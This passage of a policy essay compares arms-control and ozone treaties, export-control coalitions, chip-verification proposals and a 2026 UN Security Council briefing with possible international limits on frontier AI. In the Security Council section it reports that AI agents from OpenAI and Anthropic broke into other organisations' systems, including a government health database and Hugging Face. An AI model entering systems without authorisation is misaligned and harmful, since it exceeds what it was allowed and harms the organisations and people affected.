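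The United States is a more complicated case. It banned exports of antipersonnel mines in 1992, so the 1997 mine ban treaty cannot have caused the export ban, and it hardly used the mines after the 1991 Gulf War. In 2022 President Biden promised to follow the treaty's main rules everywhere except Korea. The last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, Textron, stopped making them in 2016, citing weak orders and the political climate. This record suggests that a treaty can influence a government that rejects it, particularly one whose allies have joined.

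The influence weakened once a major war began. Russia has used cluster munitions and antipersonnel mines heavily in Ukraine since 2022. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024, although Ukraine was a party to the landmine treaty. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosives left behind by war fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, but had risen above 5,700 by 2023.

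Some parties have since left. Lithuania withdrew from the cluster munition treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in January and February 2026. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and argued that they could not give up a weapon that Russia might use against them. Ukraine announced in 2025 it was suspending the landmine treaty, because the text does not let a country at war complete a withdrawal. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) also lists threats of new cluster munition purchases among the setbacks of 2026.

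About 160 countries remain in the landmine treaty, including Norway, which also borders Russia. But the withdrawals weaken the case for a treaty on autonomous weapons that the major powers don't join. Countries that felt safe could do without mines for two decades, but several withdrew when a neighbour that had never joined became a threat. Autonomous weapons are already in use in Ukraine, so a treaty on them would face the same pressure from the start.

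日本時事新聞 makes a similar argument for Japan. China, Russia and North Korea would probably stay out of such a treaty, so Japan would limit its own weapons while its neighbours' remained unregulated. In 2024 the Japanese government told the UN that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate without any human involvement, but that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding ones.

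Autonomous weapons would also be harder to stigmatise than landmines. Anyone who finds a mine can identify it, and mines often harm civilians years after a war. A drone that chooses its own target may look the same as one that a pilot controls, and an army could turn one into the other with a software update. Campaigners might do better with a narrower treaty, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because governments would give up less by joining it.

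### The Montreal threshold applied to AI computing power

The landmine treaty took effect after 40 ratifications and the cluster munitions treaty after 30, from any countries. A treaty on frontier AI with the same kind of rule could take effect without a single large developer. The Montreal Protocol could not have taken effect without large consumers of CFCs, because it required eleven ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of consumption.

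The table shows what would happen if negotiators used the same rule for frontier AI but counted capacity in the largest AI supercomputers, assuming at least eleven countries ratify in each case. The UN panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of this capacity, China about 15% and everyone else about 10%.

| Countries that ratify | Share of capacity | Does the treaty take effect? |
|---|---|---|
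| All countries | 100% | Yes |
| All except China | 85% | Yes |
| The United States and ten countries with almost no capacity | About 75% | Yes |
| All except the United States | 25% | No |
| All except the United States and China | 10% | No |

A treaty could therefore take effect without China but not without the United States. Other countries can reach two-thirds of the total without a given country only if that country holds no more than a third. The American share would have to fall by more than half before other countries could go ahead without the United States, so the estimate does not need to be very accurate for this result to hold.

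The US share of computing capacity would be smaller if negotiators counted each computer towards the country where it stands, because American companies have built or rented data centres abroad. The Montreal Protocol based its shares on a fixed year, which worked because CFC use changed fairly slowly. Computing capacity grows so fast that a fixed year could soon give too much weight to countries that had fallen behind. But if the figures kept changing, governments might not know whose ratification they needed.

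In 1986 the United States accounted for roughly 30% of the world's CFC consumption, slightly too little to block the Protocol alone. No country had the position that the United States has in AI today. The other large consumers therefore had a little more reason to negotiate seriously.

Negotiators could set a different threshold. The treaty could take effect without the United States only if the threshold were 25% or less, and with neither the United States nor China only if it were 10% or less. Realistically, the second threshold would have to be lower than 10%, because at 10% every other country with any of this capacity would have to join. A threshold above 85% would require both the United States and China to ratify.

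China probably has more power than the table shows, because the US Senate would be very unlikely to ratify limits that did not apply to Chinese companies. Negotiators could address this by requiring both countries to ratify the treaty before it takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty sets this condition for 44 named countries and has still not entered into force, thirty years after it opened for signature.

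A treaty among the remaining countries would cover only a tenth of the largest machines, but its members would include many of the customers. Members could refuse to buy models from companies that had not passed agreed safety tests, much as the ozone treaty's parties refused to import CFCs from outsiders. Barrett's work on the ozone treaty raises the question of whether they would carry out the threat. A complete ban on American and Chinese models would hurt the members, because few of them could build equally good replacements. Requiring tests before sale would hurt them much less, and a company that wanted to keep those customers would have some reason to comply even if its own government never joined.

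## Whether security-led forums restrain their own members or only their rivals

Officials who work on defence, disarmament and export control would probably handle any trade measure on AI chips or models. During the Cold War, people in these jobs negotiated treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their own missiles. They also ran an embargo that held back the Soviet bloc and put no limit on Western weapons. Security-led forums can evidently restrain their own members as well as their rivals, but on AI they have so far done much more to restrain rivals.

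### Arms treaties that bound their authors

| Treaty | Forum | What the strongest states gave up | Checks on compliance | Condition in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Talks in Moscow between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | No inspections; each side used its own instruments | In force; China and France never joined |
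| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | An 18-nation committee in Geneva with American and Soviet co-chairs | The right to pass nuclear weapons to others | International inspections, compulsory only for states without nuclear weapons | In force; India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | The same committee, by then larger | All biological weapons | No inspections; complaints go to the UN Security Council | In force |
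| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | US-Soviet talks | Nationwide missile defences | Satellites and other national means | Ended by US withdrawal in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | US-Soviet talks | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors at bases and factories | Ended by US withdrawal in 2019 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, by consensus | All chemical weapons | International inspectors, including at commercial plants | In force, with 193 parties |
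| New START, 2010 | US-Russian talks | Deployed strategic warheads above 1,550 each | Up to 18 inspections a year and exchanges of data | Russia suspended it in 2023; expired in February 2026 |

The three governments behind the Partial Test Ban Treaty first tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors into the Soviet Union. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year and the Soviet Union was offering three. The negotiators left out underground tests and finished the rest in less than two weeks that July. Other countries could detect a test in the open air from its fallout, so nobody had to admit inspectors. The treaty stopped the superpowers from spreading fallout over their own citizens, but they went on to conduct more than a thousand tests underground.

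The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted the countries that drafted it much less. The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the talks and submitted identical drafts in August 1967. They promised not to hand nuclear weapons to other countries and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, with no deadline. Most other states agreed not to have nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The two rivals agreed fairly easily that other countries should not have these weapons. If the United States and China agreed only to keep the most capable AI models away from other countries, they would be following this example, and neither would have to restrain itself.

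The Biological Weapons Convention banned a whole class of weapons for all its members. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little use for them. But the treaty provided no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after joining, as President Yeltsin admitted in 1992. Inspections would have been difficult anyway, because a laboratory can use much the same equipment to make vaccines and weapons. Governments spent years negotiating a system of checks, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. AI poses a similar problem, because satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not whether its chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

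Missiles are much easier to count. Under the INF Treaty the two sides destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Each side also kept inspectors permanently at the gate of one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet Union had refused such inspections for decades until Mikhail Gorbachev accepted them, so the obstacle had been at least as much political as technical.

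For AI, the Chemical Weapons Convention may be the most useful example. Its negotiators worked by consensus in a forum that included the United States, Russia and China, and they had to deal with ordinary factories that could make both pesticides and nerve agents. Several governments held trial inspections at chemical plants during the talks. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had the largest stocks of chemical weapons, agreed separately in 1990 to stop production and destroy most of what they held. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017 and the United States in 2023. The convention has not stopped every violation. Syria used chemical weapons after joining, and Britain blamed Russia for a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018.

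In all seven cases, Washington and Moscow negotiated in the same forum and took on the same duties. This seems to matter more than whether generals or environment officials negotiated. Officials who want to preserve an advantage can still accept a limit if it also removes a threat.

The four treaties negotiated in Geneva or opened to all states are still in force, while the three bilateral ones in the table have ended. The bilateral treaties were harder to keep because they dealt with weapons central to each side's military plans, and either government could end one by leaving. Nothing has replaced New START. The Chinese, Russian and American presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) sets no limits and does not mention AI.

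### Export-control coalitions before AI

While Western governments were negotiating with Moscow, they were also deciding together what not to sell it, through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). CoCom began work in Paris in 1950 and eventually had 17 members, which kept shared lists of restricted weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods. A member that wanted an exception for a sale had to ask the others, and any of them could veto it.

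CoCom had no founding treaty, and each government applied the lists through its own law. When a Japanese company, Toshiba Machine, was found to have sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could help make quieter submarine propellers, the US Congress imposed sanctions on it and its parent company. The lists were meant to let CoCom's members stay ahead. Members lost sales, sometimes large ones, but none had to build fewer computers or missiles.

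CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994, and the much weaker Wassenaar Arrangement followed two years later. Its 42 members agree on the control lists by consensus but cannot veto each other's sales. They tell one another about certain sales they have refused, but another member may still make the sale. Because Russia is a member and can object to new items, the United States and its allies have increasingly written matching national controls outside the arrangement since the invasion of Ukraine. In September 2024 the United States did this for quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, and offered licence-free trade in those items to countries that adopted equivalent rules.

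The controls on AI chips are an even looser international arrangement, though their effect is stricter. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Dutch and Japanese companies also make some of the most important machines, so the United States needed their governments' help. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but have not published its text, and the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own rules that year. The United States also applies its controls to many foreign products made with American technology, which limits its partners' choice.

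None of this creates a treaty duty between the partners, and Washington can change its policy without them. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Eleven months later the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The controls don't limit which models companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands can train with the same chips.

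### Pax Silica and the San Francisco declaration

Pax Silica is a broader project, which the United States wants to be a coalition of trusted partners that can compete with China on the supply chains behind AI, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026). The founding declaration, which the Lithuanian government has published, is mostly a list of beliefs and intentions. Its signatories "support" a trusted ecosystem of AI developers and "believe" in reducing excessive dependence on some suppliers.

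In San Francisco on 15 November 2026, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States signed the "San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity", which the State Department released. The ten governments agreed to coordinate the protection of technology and infrastructure behind advanced AI. According to the Russian news agency Sputnik, citing the State Department, this covers goods, software, materials, knowledge and components, as well as the ports, transport networks, communications and energy supplies that AI production needs.

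The ten countries plan to set up five working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the declaration leaves open how they will carry out their commitments. The declaration also contains no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes a "shared understanding" on economic security. This is the language of a political statement, and a government that ignored it would probably not break international law.

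The signatories therefore owe one another consultation and some help in stopping unauthorised technology transfers. They have not promised to limit the AI they build at home, and one of the working groups is supposed to help them use more of it. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much Congress had approved or officials had spent. A separate project worth up to $50 million would check cargo in Panama by combining customs declarations, manifests and shipping records. If it worked, it could make chip smuggling harder, which would help any later agreement that depended on knowing where chips were.

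The declaration does not name China, but its wording on economic coercion and non-market practices is almost certainly aimed at it. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the group "an exclusive small circle" that is politicising and blockading the AI supply chain. That criticism is predictable from a state newspaper, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports a similar view in India, where some have called Pax Silica a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip trade. In August the State Department had also prepared a letter that would tell the 35 signatories of its June statement on AI to choose between the American coalition and China's, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026).

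Half of the ten governments have backed some form of control elsewhere. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates joined the leaders' call in September, and Britain and Japan signed the Paris declaration six days before the San Francisco meeting. These five governments apparently did not make safety limits a condition of joining the American supply-chain group, even though it is one of the few groups whose members could enforce such limits.

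### How Montreal's trade limits differed

The Montreal Protocol's parties also refused to trade certain goods with outsiders, but they had first agreed to cut their own production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. Any state could join, and one that stayed out could keep its trade by meeting the same limits.

Even if China passed the world's strictest AI safety law, it would gain no right to buy American chips, because US export controls include no such condition. The United States imposed the controls because of what China might do with powerful AI, including in its armed forces, and it considers a slower Chinese AI industry a success in itself. The ozone treaty's parties, by contrast, wanted outsiders to join, and each new member made the treaty work better.

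The two policies also rest on different legal arguments. The ozone negotiators expected to rely on trade law's exception for measures that protect life and health. China challenged the American chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and the United States replied that the organization could not review American national security matters. A government using the health exception would have to show that it was not simply discriminating against a rival, so it would need a comparable rule at home.

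The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to the Montreal Protocol, although disarmament diplomats wrote it. Its parties may not trade the most dangerous chemicals on its lists with countries outside the treaty, and since 2000 the ban has also covered a second group with some commercial uses. American chemical companies urged the Senate to approve the convention in 1997, partly because they would have lost foreign customers if the United States had stayed out. Security officials can therefore write trade limits that support a shared rule and encourage other countries to accept it, but there is no such rule for AI.

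### Proposals to attach chip controls to a shared limit

Several writers have proposed such a rule. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes a coalition whose members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other countries, and use export controls to stop non-members from undermining the arrangement. The name refers to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that accepted safeguards. Scher and colleagues drafted a superintelligence treaty that goes further and would cap training and closely monitor chips.

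A scheme of this kind would depend on checking how people use chips after buying them. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) describes one method:

- Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training.
- The developer would keep the data and code for each large training run.
- Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to see whether the developer's account was true.
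- Governments would track chip sales, so that nobody could build up a large hidden supply.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, 2024) proposes a more automatic approach, in which security features on the chip itself could confirm its location or make some uses depend on a licence that the owner had to renew. These features would need to withstand attempts by well-funded governments to break them, which would be difficult because the chips would be in those governments' own data centres.

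In the simplest version, the United States and its partners could require developers at home to pass agreed safety tests, then sell chips to any country that applied the same tests and admitted inspectors. China would have something to gain, since it has long wanted looser export controls. The United States has set conditions on chip exports before. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a rule under which foreign data centres could receive more chips if they met security standards, though the Trump administration withdrew it that May. Those standards were meant to prevent theft and smuggling and did not restrict what American developers could train.

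The main objection is that the United States would have to accept a limit before it could credibly ask others to accept one, and it now rejects even a global discussion that might lead to one. Without an American limit, inspections attached to chip sales would only be a more intrusive export control.

China also has reason to distrust monitored chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible security weaknesses in chips sold to China, after American legislators had proposed compulsory location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors and argued publicly against building in kill switches. An international inspecting body that could also examine American data centres might ease the suspicion, but Beijing would still worry that the United States could cut off supplies in a trade dispute. Trump's willingness to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China for a share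 of the revenue suggests that Washington already sees export controls as something to bargain with.

The leverage may not last either. Huawei and other Chinese companies are making their own AI chips, smugglers have brought in American ones, and developers are learning to do more with less computation. All three make access to American chips less valuable, so an offer that might interest China now could be fairly unattractive in five years. Enforcement is also difficult because Nvidia and its suppliers lose customers when governments enforce chip controls, and they lobby against the controls. The ozone treaty's trade limits, as Barrett pointed out, protected its members' own industries.

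Other countries have some power over the United States. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has signed both the September call and the Paris declaration. In principle, the Netherlands and Japan could refuse equipment to any country without binding limits on frontier AI, including the United States, which would be equivalent to Montreal's trade article. This is hard to imagine in practice, because ASML makes an essential part of those machines in California, so American law applies to them, and both governments depend on the United States for their defence.

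### The Security Council's power to bind every state

A treaty or a coalition binds only those that join, but the UN Security Council can impose duties on every UN member. Once it decides under Article 39 of the UN Charter that something threatens international peace, it can order states to act. A resolution needs nine votes from the Council's 15 members and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States.

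The UN Security Council usually responds to a particular war or government, but in April 2004 all 15 members voted for resolution 1540, which set general rules for every country. Two months earlier the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad through a network that used private suppliers in several countries. Existing treaties dealt mainly with states. The resolution requires every government to outlaw attempts by non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, to make or obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to secure sensitive materials and control their export.

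The method was much faster than a treaty because nobody had to wait for ratifications. Some governments complained that 15 states were making law for all the others. Enforcement has been mild, because the committee in charge collects national reports and arranges help but cannot punish anyone. The resolution also states that its duties do not alter rights and obligations under the existing weapons treaties, so the five permanent members kept their nuclear arsenals. They used the strongest legal power in the UN system to restrain private groups and, indirectly, less careful governments.

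### The Council's meeting on frontier AI, 23 September 2026

France held the Security Council's monthly presidency in September 2026 and called a meeting on AI during the General Assembly's busiest week. The Council had discussed AI several times since 2023, but the NYU Center on International Cooperation considers this its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, explained the decision a month later in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, although both companies had promised better security, and he doubted that governments knew about every case. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health statistics database.

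France also had to show that the subject belonged in the Council. It argued that AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. This would connect AI to threats the Council already deals with, as in resolution 1540.

Four outsiders spoke. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN scientific panel, told members that the summer's AI agents had taken actions "that would be crimes if committed by a human", as Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reported. He called for licensing of frontier AI and said the companies could slow down if they chose to. The other three ran AI companies, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their proposals:

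- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and a fast system for reporting incidents. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify each other's commitments.
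- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked, proposed that companies should have to share full records of what their agents do. He also warned against leaving powerful AI to a few companies and countries.

Altman added that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The company heads asked governments for more rules than several governments in the room wanted.

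The permanent members disagreed. Barrot urged states to write rules together under the UN and strengthen oversight, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Britain wanted more openness from companies and better protection against accidents. China's ambassador called for cooperation that gave equal weight to development and security. Michael Kratsios, for the United States, said rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's representative accepted that humans must control AI but said each state should decide on the controls for itself. The meeting was a briefing, so members made statements and did not vote on measures.

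### What could get past the veto

The United States still rejects global governance of AI, and Trump repeated that position in the General Assembly the day before the Council met. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, quoted in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Under this administration, the United States seems almost certain to veto any general limit on frontier development, and Russia's speech suggests that Russia might too.

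Even mild texts have won little support. When Slovenia organised a joint statement on AI and international security in December 2025, only Denmark, France and Greece joined it, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, published two weeks before the September meeting, found that the permanent members did not agree enough to create a dedicated body or agenda item on AI. It recommends regular briefings, more use of the Council's existing expert groups, and a clearer view of when AI amounts to a threat to peace under Article 39. These steps could prepare members to act quickly after a disaster, much as the Council did after Khan's confession, but they would not restrict anyone in the meantime.

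A resolution modelled on 1540 has better prospects, though its effect would depend on whom it covered. Private companies are non-state actors too, so it could cover AI developers. If the Council ordered every government to license and test its frontier developers, the heaviest duties would fall on the United States and China, where most of those developers are. Such a resolution would restrain the strongest states much more than 1540 did, so they would probably veto it.

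The two countries might accept an agreement about terrorists and criminals. Resolution 1540 already requires governments to outlaw private work on biological weapons, whatever tools people use, so Amodei's proposed ban would partly repeat existing law. A new agreement could add duties to protect powerful models from theft and to report attempts to misuse them. Both countries would have some extra work, since their companies own the models most worth stealing, but their developers could keep training more capable ones.
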